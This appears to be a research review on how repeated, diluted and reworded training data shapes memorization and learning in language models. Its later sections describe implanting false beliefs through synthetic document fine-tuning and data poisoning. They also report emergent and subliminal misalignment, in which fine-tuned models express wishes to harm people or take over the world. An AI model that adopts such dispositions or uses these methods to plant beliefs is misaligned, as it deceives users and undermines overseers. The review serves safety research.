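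The high scores at large repeat counts clearly come from memorization, though. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, accuracy fell to roughly zero at every level of contamination. This result is weaker evidence against small gains in mathematical ability, because the uncontaminated 344-million-parameter model solved only about two of the 5,000 reworded problems, and a slightly better model might still have solved almost none.

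Contaminated models also had trouble reciting long solutions. The team found that the loss on the token at position t of a solution usually follows E + A × t^(−α), with constants fitted separately for each model. A model that samples tokens at random according to their probabilities then reproduces a solution of T tokens with probability

P(T) ≈ exp(−E × (T−1) − A/(1−α) × (T^(1−α) − 1))

There are two opposing effects here. Each additional token is another chance to go wrong, but the further the model gets into a memorized text, the surer it becomes of what follows. With A = 0.1, some illustrative values are:

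| Constants | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| E = 0.1, α = 0.5 | 0.0008% | practically zero |
| E = 0, α = 0.5 | 17% | 0.2% |
| E = 0, α = 1.5 | 84% | 82% |

Adding copies moves a model down the table. In the last row, the model becomes certain so quickly that length hardly matters. Accuracy also depends on how random the sampling is. With 1,000 copies, switching from always choosing the most probable token to sampling at the model's own probabilities cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40. A test that samples only a few times may therefore miss a memorized text.

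### Dilution

The two Hubble corpora contain the same planted texts with the same numbers of copies, but the larger one adds 400 billion tokens of other text. On nearly every test, models trained on the larger corpus memorized the planted texts less well.

Schaeffer and colleagues found the same when they kept the number of copies fixed and trained on up to 16 times as much fresh text. More fresh text improves the model in general, which lowers the loss on the test, but it also weakens the model's memory of the solutions, which raises the loss. The second effect was stronger with many copies, so the loss rose, while with few copies it fell. The change from falling to rising loss came at about 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at just one copy for the 93-million-parameter model.

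The effect of dilution seems to conflict with experiments in which roughly the same number of poisoned documents was enough to compromise models trained on corpora of very different sizes. But dilution simultaneously reduces the planted texts' share of the corpus, increases the distance between copies, and adds more text after the last copy.

### The order of training

To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and confined the copies to one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model no longer showed any memory of them on the tests. When they all came in the last quarter, it remembered more than a model trained with the copies spread throughout.

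The number of copies and their share of the training run were the same in each case, so share can't fully explain how well a model remembers a text. For texts with 256 copies, the model's memory improved until it had seen the last copy, then declined. It remembered the late copies better, even though the learning rate had dropped by then.

Earlier evidence on this point was less clear. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, describes one group's prediction that models would more often memorize text seen later in training. The group found no such effect at first and confirmed it only after refining its methods.

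To protect privacy, Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive text early in training and diluting it with more data. A developer who wants a model to recall a small set of documents would do the reverse. Removing a text after training is harder. Wei and colleagues tried three methods for making a finished model forget selected texts, and all three also damaged its memory of similar texts it was supposed to keep.

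### Forgetting between copies

If a model forgets between exposures, the distance between copies should matter. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 100-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text without repetition, and at several points compared its loss on text from earlier in training with its loss on new text. The model's advantage on earlier text was largest about 150 million tokens after it had trained on that text, and most of the advantage disappeared between 1 billion and 5 billion tokens after. The model forgot at the same rate early and late in training, although the learning rate was constant.

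Zuo and colleagues call this interval the memorization window. For comparison, these are the average distances between copies in the Hubble corpora:

| Copies | 100-billion-token corpus | 500-billion-token corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 billion tokens | 125 billion |
| 16 | 6.3 billion | 31 billion |
| 64 | 1.6 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 256 | 0.4 billion | 2 billion |

In the larger corpus, the 1-billion-parameter Hubble model showed weak memory of book passages at 64 copies and near-perfect detection at 256. The average gap between copies also falls from outside the window to inside it over that range, but it may not explain the improvement, since the number of copies quadruples too. For the 8-billion-parameter model, detection was almost perfect at 64 copies, despite an average gap of nearly 8 billion tokens. Larger models may forget more slowly, as Zuo and colleagues expect, or effects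 too small to measure may add up over many exposures.

They propose repeating valuable text only when the model has begun to forget it. To test this, they trained models on 800 million tokens of mathematical text in the same order on every pass, with different amounts of web text added:

| Web text per pass | Mathematics score peaked after |
|---|---|
| 50 million tokens | about 30 passes |
| 150 million tokens | about 125 passes |
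| 800 million tokens | about 175 passes |

The support for their explanation is weak. Going from 50 million to 150 million tokens of web text makes each pass only 12% longer, which seems far too small a change in spacing to delay the peak fourfold. A little web text also worked much better than none, and the researchers acknowledge that spacing can't explain this. The variety that the web text adds probably matters more here, as in the experiments that mixed specialist and general text. There is stronger evidence that the loss advantage fades over a window than that timing repeats to match this window improves training.

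### Memories that don't show up in tests

A model may retain traces of a text it can't recite. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) tracked texts that two models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, had apparently seen once, early in training. They kept only texts complex enough that a compression program could not shrink them by more than a fifth. At regular points in training, they gave the model 32 tokens from a text and counted how many changes would turn its continuation into the actual next 64 tokens.

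The models never memorized most of these texts. But for some, a model's continuation was almost entirely wrong at one point in training and nearly right later, even though the researchers found no further exposure to the text. They suspected that the model had stored the text all along and that later training had only changed the parameters enough for the model to produce it.

To test this, they took the model from the earlier point in training, added a little random noise to its parameters, repeated this 200 times, and kept the best continuation. This recovered many of the hidden texts. The same procedure failed on texts the model had seen but not memorized and on texts it had yet to see, so random noise alone doesn't produce such matches. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model did not reliably recover the hidden texts. These texts had unusually low loss, so a developer could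 use loss to look for them.

It is less certain that the models were trained on these texts only once. Duan and colleagues used deduplicated data and repeated the analysis after excluding texts that shared a run of 30 tokens with another, but a stock message with small variations could pass both filters. Their examples include an automatic reply from an Ubuntu help channel and a standard blog disclaimer. In the Ubuntu reply, later versions of the model add a command for joining the channel that isn't in the original passage, which suggests that the model had been trained on other versions of the message. Some of the memorized texts may therefore have returned because the models continued to be trained on near-copies.

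Other work casts doubt on memorization from a single exposure. *Position* describes controlled experiments from 2024 in which models needed substantial repetition to memorize a text word for word. When the experimenters traced how a model produced memorized tokens, they found that in more than half of the cases it relied on parts it uses for language in general. Schaeffer and colleagues say these findings may conflict with their own single-copy result, and suggest that MATH may be easier to detect because it differs so much from the surrounding web text. The two findings are compatible if one exposure usually lowers the loss on a text slightly and only rarely enables the model to reproduce it word for word.

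## Reworded documents compared with exact copies

A developer who wants a model to learn a message can easily have a language model rewrite it many times, as news stories, textbook chapters or forum answers, instead of repeating the same page. Rewording usually helps a model use what it has learned, but helps less with reciting it. It is less clear how long a capable model keeps treating the new versions as new text.

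### Rewording the planted texts

Wei and colleagues tested this by training two more Hubble models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the 100-billion-token corpus with the same kind of planted texts as before. This time they replaced the copies of the invented biographies, and of questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, with rewordings by GPT-4.1 mini. A biography assigned 64 copies now appeared in 64 different versions. A program rejected any version that had lost one of the personal details.

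When the prompt contained the whole biography except for one detail, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies always picked the right detail from a list, while the one trained on rewordings did so 89% of the time. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the model trained on rewordings did better at high repeat counts. This is probably because exact copies let a model rely on the surrounding words as a cue. Across 64 rewordings, hardly anything stays the same except the name and the details, so the model has to connect those directly. The benefit seems to require a larger model, since the 1-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings could not write out the details at all.

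Rewording the exam questions didn't work. Both models answered the original questions no better than chance.

Biographies and exam questions differ in what stays the same after rewording. Every version of a biography contains the same rare strings, such as a name and an email address, and the correct test answer is one of those strings. Two versions of an exam question may share little except their meaning, and the answer is just the letter of an option. To benefit from reworded versions, the model has to recognize that two differently worded questions mean the same thing.

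These models may also have been too weak to show a benefit. Without planted texts, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 28% on MMLU after training on 100 billion tokens, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After 500 billion tokens, it scored 54%. A stronger model might have benefited from the rewordings, but Wei and colleagues planted them only in the smaller corpus.

### Stating a fact and using it

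Fine-tuning experiments show more clearly what varied wording adds. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained the models either on the same statement, repeated in two fixed formats, or on 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

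The researchers then asked new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. They marked each answer twice. The strict mark required the right conclusion, while the lenient mark also accepted an answer that only stated the relevant fact. The difference between the two scores, which shows how often a model stated the fact without reaching the right conclusion, was 26 to 28 percentage points after training on repeated statements and 3 to 4 after training on varied examples. Training on the repeated statement for eight times as long did not consistently improve results on questions that required using the fact.

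The varied examples also contained more information, because some spelled out consequences. To check whether this explained the result, O'Neill and colleagues trained models on 24 prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it. The difference still fell from 27.4 points to 5.4, so most of the benefit came from expressing the same fact in different ways.

Varied wording also did less damage to other knowledge. After the researchers taught a model twenty facts in a row, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts if they had taught every fact by repeating one statement, and 46% if they had used varied examples. The difference came from how they taught the later facts. In a separate experiment with ten later facts, the model correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about the original fact when the later facts were taught with repeated statements, and 44% to 48% when they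 were taught with varied examples. How the model had learned the original fact made no clear difference.

The models retained some trace of the forgotten facts. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of its log-probability gain from training. More than two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact.

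The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. Repeating one sentence changed the parameters more than training on varied examples for the same number of steps, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. Variety may therefore protect earlier facts partly by keeping the changes small.

Exact repetition can also affect how a model uses the text in its context. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes small models trained on up to 100 million words. Adding exact repetitions to the training data reduced how much the models benefited from having the relevant source text in context by 0.81 nats (a unit of loss), while adding restatements increased the benefit by 0.80 nats. The harm from exact repetition mostly disappeared when the two copies were in separate stretches of training text. Copies placed side by side probably train a model to predict that text will repeat,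 which copies scattered across a corpus would not do.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) took variety much further. It studied synthetic document fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on thousands of machine-written documents that all treat some claim as true. The experiments mostly used Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that had already been through post-training.

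The researchers began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. In one such world, professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F. A language model then proposed types of document, such as news articles and academic papers, and specific ideas for each type. It wrote, criticized and revised the documents. The standard set had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total, and cost about $80 to generate. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because a model trained on the documents alone tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

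They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, and measured what they call belief depth, meaning how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary pretraining. They looked for three signs of it:

- **Generality.** The model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. A model that believes in hot ovens might write the wrong temperature into the code for a smart oven, or allow for it when estimating what a bakery spends on maintenance.
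- **Robustness.** The model keeps to the claim when told that its training contained something false, when asked to find errors in a text that makes the claim, or when another model argues against it.
- **Internal representation.** A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, sorts the claim with true statements instead of false ones.

Synthetic documents did well on all three for most claims. Putting the claim in the model's instructions also affected its behaviour on related tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim under pressure.

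To test the effect of variety, Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the low end, all the documents were paraphrases of the original description. More variety made little difference when they asked the model directly about the claim, but it greatly improved performance on the generality tests, where the model had to apply the claim to something else. A developer who checks only direct answers could therefore conclude that paraphrases are enough.

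The diverse documents vary in content as well as wording. A paraphrase of the cake description repeats its content, whereas a safety manual for bakery kitchens describes how hotter ovens would affect burns and ventilation. The diverse documents may help because they include more of the consequences that the tests cover. O'Neill and colleagues' control suggests that varying the wording alone can have a large effect, but they tested single sentences in much smaller models.

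Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The models typically began to accept the false claims between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (1 million to 5 million tokens). Adding more documents continued to increase acceptance of the least plausible claims.

Repetition could make up for much of this. In another set of runs, the researchers kept the amount of training fixed and reduced the number of distinct documents. With 2,000 documents instead of 40,000, the model goes through each one about 20 times. For plausible claims, they could use substantially fewer documents without weakening the model's belief. For one blatantly false claim, belief on open-ended questions dropped from 80% to 50%. Those questions are about the claim itself, where variety mattered least, so the result doesn't show that 20 passes over a small set would work as well as a larger set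 when the model has to apply the claim.

Stating the claim clearly and consistently across documents helped much more than making the documents realistic, which contributed little. Attributing the claim to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no real difference.

### Where implanted beliefs break down

How well a claim took hold depended heavily on how plausible it already was to the model. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question explained around 60% of the variation. Claims that contradicted basic science were brittle. For example, one model learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used this false law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

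A stricter probing test detected even false claims that had seemed well established. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to separate the true from the false. The probes caught most of the false claims and missed only the most plausible ones, which were invented events set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set before. Detecting a claim this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probes may respond to quirks of synthetic text, such as its frequent words of surprise.

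Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts, and they say they did not test values or larger systems of belief. A model can believe that AI assistants behave a certain way without being disposed to behave that way itself. Varied documents would plausibly also work better than copies for changing a disposition, because a disposition has to show up in situations that the documents never describe. But the experiments didn't measure this or how many documents it would take. Slocum and colleagues also added the documents after post-training, so no later training could weaken the effect.

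### Paraphrasing and retelling

Some studies find that paraphrasing helps greatly, and others find that it does nothing or hurts. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, traced some of the disagreement to batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes before each parameter update. They continued training the OLMo 2 models (1 billion to 32 billion parameters) on scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports too recent to be in the original training data. Every batch contained a version of each document, and general text filled the rest.

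With small batches, a model trained on exact copies improved for about 20 exposures and then got sharply worse, while a model that cycled through the original and nine paraphrases improved for about 40. With batches of 256, training on exact copies worked nearly as well as paraphrasing on questions that required inference. Larger batches contain more general text for each copy, which seems to prevent the same overfitting that paraphrasing prevents. Two earlier results fit this pattern. Paraphrasing raised recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6% in a study that used batches of 96, but made recall worse in one that used batches of 2,048.

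Batch size can't be the whole explanation. The Hubble models trained with batches of 1,024, and rewording still improved recall from a name alone.

Lee and colleagues also tried what they call auxiliary views, which retell a document as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a set of questions and answers. In their most realistic test, they resumed the original pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model from a late point, with batches of 1,024, and gave every version the same number of tokens about the documents. The model then answered multiple-choice questions:

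| Added training text | Facts stated in the document | Facts that must be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original document only | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and retellings | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Retellings only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

There were only 322 inference questions, so the small difference between copies and paraphrases on them could easily be due to chance. The advantage of retellings is larger and appears on both kinds of question. Surprisingly, the model answered questions about the original best when it had trained only on retellings, even though these contained the exact words of the answers less often than the original did. But when measured by the probability it gave to the exact answer as the end of a sentence, the model did worse on stated facts with retellings alone than with the original alone,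 so copies still have an advantage when the precise wording matters.

Lee and colleagues used eleven different models to write the retellings. Neither the writing model's size nor its own accuracy on the subject predicted how much the trained model learned, which suggests that the retellings don't work by passing on the writing model's knowledge. Results were better when the writing model produced more text. Every training run had the same token budget, so more text meant fewer repeats of each retelling. This is another sign that variety itself was useful.

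### When rewordings begin to act like duplicates

Kazdan and colleagues found that a translation acts partly as a repeat of the original when a capable model trains on it. They compared the documents' gradients, which are the parameter adjustments each document would produce, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated.

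They also tested how well this similarity distinguished an altered version of a document from an unrelated document. Early in training it did no better than guessing, because the gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language and capitalization. It improved as training went on, and larger models reached any given level of performance in fewer steps. The alterations included translations, swapped characters, missing words and odd capitals, but no paraphrases. A paraphrase stays in the same language and shares many words with the original, so its gradient would probably match the original's at least as well as a translation's would.

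From this, Kazdan and colleagues derive a formula for how many independent documents a redundant collection is worth:

effective documents = n ÷ (1 + ρ × (n − 1) ÷ K)

Here n is the number of documents, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ is roughly the gradient similarity between two versions of the same meaning. For a single message written in 1,000 ways, K is 1, and some illustrative values of ρ give:

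| Gradient similarity (ρ) | Effective documents |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 |

The effective number of versions can't exceed about 1/ρ, however many a developer adds. As models become more capable, ρ rises, and the same collection is equivalent to a smaller amount of fresh data.

Redundancy also grows with the size of a corpus. Kazdan and colleagues converted 192 million educational web pages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured the distance from each page to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. As the samples grew, this distance shrank at a predictable rate until they reached about 10 million pages, then shrank much faster. In a corpus of 44 million machine-rewritten web pages, the faster shrinking began at a tenth of that sample size.

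That corpus comes from *Recycling the Web* (2025), which reports that rewriting largely preserved the meaning of the pages, although it changed some of them considerably. Rewriting may have made different pages more alike, or the originals may have been less varied to begin with. Kazdan and colleagues didn't measure the originals, so their comparison doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The evidence that redundancy from rewording harms a finished model is indirect, because it comes from exact copies in models of up to 344 million parameters. With a limited pool of documents, the smaller models followed the usual scaling law, but the larger ones did increasingly worse than it predicts. Kazdan and colleagues describe exact copies as a worst case. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that a repeated pool damages general ability, but they also tested only exact copies, and they note that deduplicated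 corpora still contain paraphrased templates. If a strong model treats rewordings as duplicates, a message repeated in many wordings could do similar damage, but these experiments don't test that.

### Whether the advantage of variety lasts

Similar gradients are a drawback for a developer who wants more training data, but they can help one who wants to teach a message. Kazdan and colleagues treat a gradient as the sum of a part common to all documents, a part that depends on meaning and a part that depends on wording. When a model trains on many rewordings, the meaning parts add up while the wording parts largely cancel out. When it trains on exact copies, both add up, so the model learns the exact wording along with the message. This would explain why rewordings improved recall from a name alone but made the Hubble model slightly worse at filling a gap in the original biography.

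The same reasoning suggests that the advantage of rewording over copying should shrink in very capable models. If nearly all of a gradient depends on a document's meaning, training on an exact copy has almost the same effect as training on a paraphrase.

So far, experiments on learning suggest the opposite. Lee and colleagues found that retellings barely helped the 1-billion-parameter model, and that their advantage grew with model size up to 32 billion parameters. With small batches, paraphrases helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters. Slocum and colleagues also report that synthetic documents were more effective in larger models. Small models may be unable to recognize that two versions have the same meaning, in which case they can't combine what they learn from each. The advantage of rewording might then rise with capability before it falls.

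Retellings also differ from paraphrases in a way the formula leaves out. A textbook chapter explains why a claim is true, and a safety manual applies it to a new situation, so neither means quite the same thing as the original. A developer with a fixed number of training tokens is therefore probably better off with documents that apply a message to different situations than with more paraphrases of one description, especially for a large model.

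## Fine-tuning for many epochs on few examples

Many developers who avoid repeating pretraining text train on their fine-tuning examples several times. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good answer. The model trains by next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but the loss usually counts only the answer's tokens.

Good example answers take a lot of work to produce, especially for models that reason at length before answering. Experts have to write out the reasoning, or a stronger model has to generate it and the developer has to check the results. Another pass over existing examples takes only some computing power. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) lists typical choices: two epochs over more than two million examples for Olmo 3, two or three epochs for DeepSeek-R1, and, among other reasoning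 models, 5 for s1 and 15 for LIMO. Developers tend to report the number of epochs as a detail of the training recipe, without testing alternatives.

### A few examples many times, or many examples once

Kopiczko and colleagues tested the alternatives. They fine-tuned three base models that had no post-training, Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. The examples came from Olmo 3's own post-training data and covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation. Each included a long chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer. They drew sets of 200 to 51,200 examples, each contained in the next larger one.

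They compared runs with the same number of parameter updates. Since the models processed one example per update,

updates = epochs × distinct examples

With 51,200 updates, a model can train on 51,200 examples once or on 400 examples 128 times. The researchers picked the learning rate that worked best for a single epoch on the full set, which if anything favours the single pass.

They tested the models on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. These are the average scores across the three tests:

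| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

All three models did far better with 8 or 16 passes over a smaller set than with one pass over the largest. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance, but gaps of around 20 points in three models are unlikely to be.

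A developer who relied on held-out loss would have chosen fewer epochs. On 1,000 examples kept out of training, Olmo's loss rose substantially with more epochs, even as its test scores improved. In pretraining, such a rise usually means that the data has been repeated too many times. But a held-out example contains only one way of reasoning to an answer, so a model that reaches the same answer another way gets a high loss on that example, even though its answer would be marked correct on a test.

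The improvement levelled off as the models memorized their examples. The researchers measured memorization by token accuracy, the share of answer tokens in the training examples that the model ranked as the most probable next token. Olmo's token accuracy was 76% after one epoch, 92% after 8, 98% after 16 and 100% after 32, and by then its test score had stopped rising. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest adding epochs until token accuracy reaches its maximum.

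That would be too late for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, which did best after 8 epochs, at a token accuracy of 96%. At 128 epochs, its score was less than half as high. Either the extra passes or the lack of variety could be responsible, because the fixed budget meant that the 128-epoch run also had far fewer distinct examples than the 8-epoch run.

More distinct examples can still help if they come from a good source. In another experiment, Olmo trained on math solutions written by a Qwen3 model with either 0.6 billion or 8 billion parameters. Increasing the budget from 6,400 to 25,600 updates raised the best average score from 26.1% to 35.5% with solutions from the larger model, but the score stayed at about 21% with solutions from the smaller one.

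Repetition also caused less forgetting. Olmo's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell less after many epochs on the same 200 examples than after one epoch on a much larger set, with the same number of updates. A plausible reason is that once a model has memorized its examples, its loss is near zero and further updates barely change its parameters, whereas new examples keep changing them.

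This seems to conflict with O'Neill and colleagues' experiments on invented facts, where repeating one statement damaged other knowledge more than varied examples did. But 200 reasoning examples, each up to 10,000 tokens long, contain far more variety than a single statement.

### Learning to finish an answer

Much of the improvement came from the models learning to end their answers. They could write up to 30,000 tokens per problem, three times the length of the longest training example, and any answer still unfinished at that point counted as wrong. Averaged over the three tests, Olmo finished 24% of its answers after one epoch and 89% after 32.

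A separate evaluation on GPQA shows how much this matters:

| Olmo's training | Answers finished | Correct, of those finished | Correct, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch on 51,200 examples | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| 4 epochs on 12,800 | 62% | 46% | 28% |
| 16 epochs on 3,200 | 99% | 41% | 40% |

Accuracy tripled overall but hardly changed among finished answers. If the single-epoch model had finished every answer and been right as often as it was on those it did finish, it would have scored 43%, slightly better than the 16-epoch model. Learning to finish could therefore explain the whole improvement on this test. But the single-epoch model probably finished the easier questions more often. The 16-epoch model was almost as accurate on its finished answers while also answering the harder questions, so its reasoning may also have improved somewhat.

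Oddly, a single epoch doesn't teach a model to stop, even though every training example ends and the models in all three rows trained on exactly 51,200 endings. Repetition made the models much more confident in their predictions, which may make them less likely to wander. But Kopiczko and colleagues found no definite cause and present the advantage of repetition as an open problem.

They tentatively suggest that repetition draws out abilities the model already had from pretraining. A few hundred examples could hardly teach a model enough physics and chemistry to explain its GPQA scores. Examples with wrong answers also worked about as well as examples with right ones. After 16 epochs on 400 examples, Olmo scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 when the examples had wrong answers and 37.3% when they had right ones. On GPQA, the scores were 29.3% and 23.4%. The wrong answers may have come from harder problems,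 which could have made up for the errors, but if the model had been learning mathematics from these examples, the errors should have hurt its scores more.

Evidence against this reading would include a fine-tuned model that reliably solves problems the base model never solves in thousands of attempts, even when researchers force the base model to give an answer. Olmo solved 80% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in 16 attempts after 16 epochs, up from 47% after one epoch. This doesn't establish that it gained new ability, because unfinished attempts counted as failures here too. An equally large benefit from repetition on a skill that pretraining could not have taught, such as calculating in an invented notation, would also count against this reading.

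If the reading is right, these results suggest that a few hundred examples can change how a model uses knowledge it already has. They provide little evidence about whether a few repeated examples can give it new knowledge. The first effect is closer to what a developer wants from documents meant to shape behaviour, although finishing an answer is a much simpler habit than, for example, admitting mistakes.

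### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world when asked questions unrelated to code.

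The original demonstration probably made the effect look stronger than it usually is. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on the eight main questions, which had been chosen because their answers were interesting, and about 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model for one epoch on 5,400 examples of insecure code, trained another copy on secure code, and compared how the two completed 240 neutral sentences. One sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. The secure-code copy serves as a control because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

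GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both training runs. These were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters.

Misalignment also appeared late. The researchers saved copies of each model during training and counted a copy as safe if it was not more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart by a statistically significant amount. By the last safe copy, the model had learned on average 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early could have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. In one DeepSeek run, the last safe copy had trained on only about 1,000 examples. Smaller shifts may have begun earlier without reaching statistical significance.

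Training used each example only once, so emergent misalignment doesn't require repeated text. But the thousands of examples all contained the same kind of bad behaviour, and in that respect the data is more like one message reworded many times than one document repeated.

Smaller models can become misaligned too if the examples are different. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) worked with models of 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. They wrote harmful answers for twelve kinds of request, combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). One epoch on 4,100 examples of a single kind was enough to misalign a model. The misalignment spread easily to other subjects but less easily to other tasks, so a model trained to give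 bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries.

### Misalignment from one epoch to the next

Askin and colleagues also measured misalignment after each of three epochs, but in a different experiment, where the model trained on answers that looked harmless. Their results therefore don't show what happens when a model trains repeatedly on harmful examples.

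The experiment tested subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output although the output doesn't visibly display the trait. It had four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on one of the twelve harmful sets. This copy was the teacher.
2. The teacher answered 240 ordinary requests five times each.
3. Another language model scored the answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those with at least 60 on both.
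4. A fresh copy of Llama, the student, trained on the remaining answers for three epochs.

They then gave the student requests of all twelve kinds. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. The figures below are averages over teachers misaligned on each of the twelve sets. The first row shows ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the others show forms of distillation, in which the teacher guides the student more directly.

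| How the student learned | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the teacher's filtered answers | 31.9% | 33.0% | 33.5% |
| Matching all of the teacher's token probabilities on those answers | 40.2% | 43.0% | 43.5% |
| Writing its own answers, with the teacher scoring each token | 34.8% | 40.8% | 42.2% |

Llama's misalignment rate before any of this training was 6.7%, measured on a smaller set of evaluations. Most of the increase therefore came from the first pass over at most 1,200 short, harmless-looking answers. Two further passes of ordinary fine-tuning added only 1.6 points, and even that rise is doubtful, because the paper's summary gives 29.8% instead of 33.5% for what appears to be the same three-epoch result.

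The second epoch mattered more for Qwen3-14B. Its average rate across the four tasks under ordinary fine-tuning rose from about 25% to 30%, then to 31%. Both models levelled off by the second epoch, much sooner than the reasoning scores in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments. The third method improved for longer, but its student wrote new answers in each epoch, so only the requests repeated.

The kind of request affected misalignment more than the amount of training did. A student trained on teachers' answers to mathematical problems was much less misaligned than one trained on their answers to ordinary requests, even though it trained on about six times as many answers. With ordinary fine-tuning, the average misalignment rate on medical and sports questions was 25.6% after training on the mathematical answers and 57.6% after training on the answers to ordinary requests.

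These results don't show how few harmful examples could misalign a model if it trained on them many times. Askin and colleagues trained on openly harmful answers for only one epoch. They also didn't test replacing distinct examples with repeats while keeping the number of updates fixed, a test Kopiczko and colleagues ran for reasoning.

Training loss provides indirect evidence of how repetition affects behavior. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters on insecure code and several kinds of bad advice. In most cases, the lower a model's loss on its training data, the more misaligned it became on unrelated questions. Exceptions included some runs of the model Phi-4, in which the loss fell quickly and then levelled off.

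To look for a way around it, they trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning rate schedules and searched for a run that had learned the advice better than another but was also better aligned. On the larger question sets, the biggest alignment advantage they found was between 1.5 and about 4 points on a 100-point scale. The correlation between training loss and alignment was 0.84 on 320 questions from a harmfulness test and 0.51 on 200 everyday questions.

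Repeating an example lowers the loss on it, so extra epochs should increase misalignment until the model has little left to learn from its examples. The early levelling off in the student models fits this prediction. But the prediction is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate and its schedule, not the number of repeats, and they searched for exceptions with only one model and one dataset.

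The late onset that Schreiber and Goldstein observed is also consistent with this. A model can already write insecure code in nearly every test while its loss on the examples is still falling. Developers may therefore be safest stopping training well before full memorization, the stopping point Kopiczko and colleagues recommend, at least when some of the examples might be bad.

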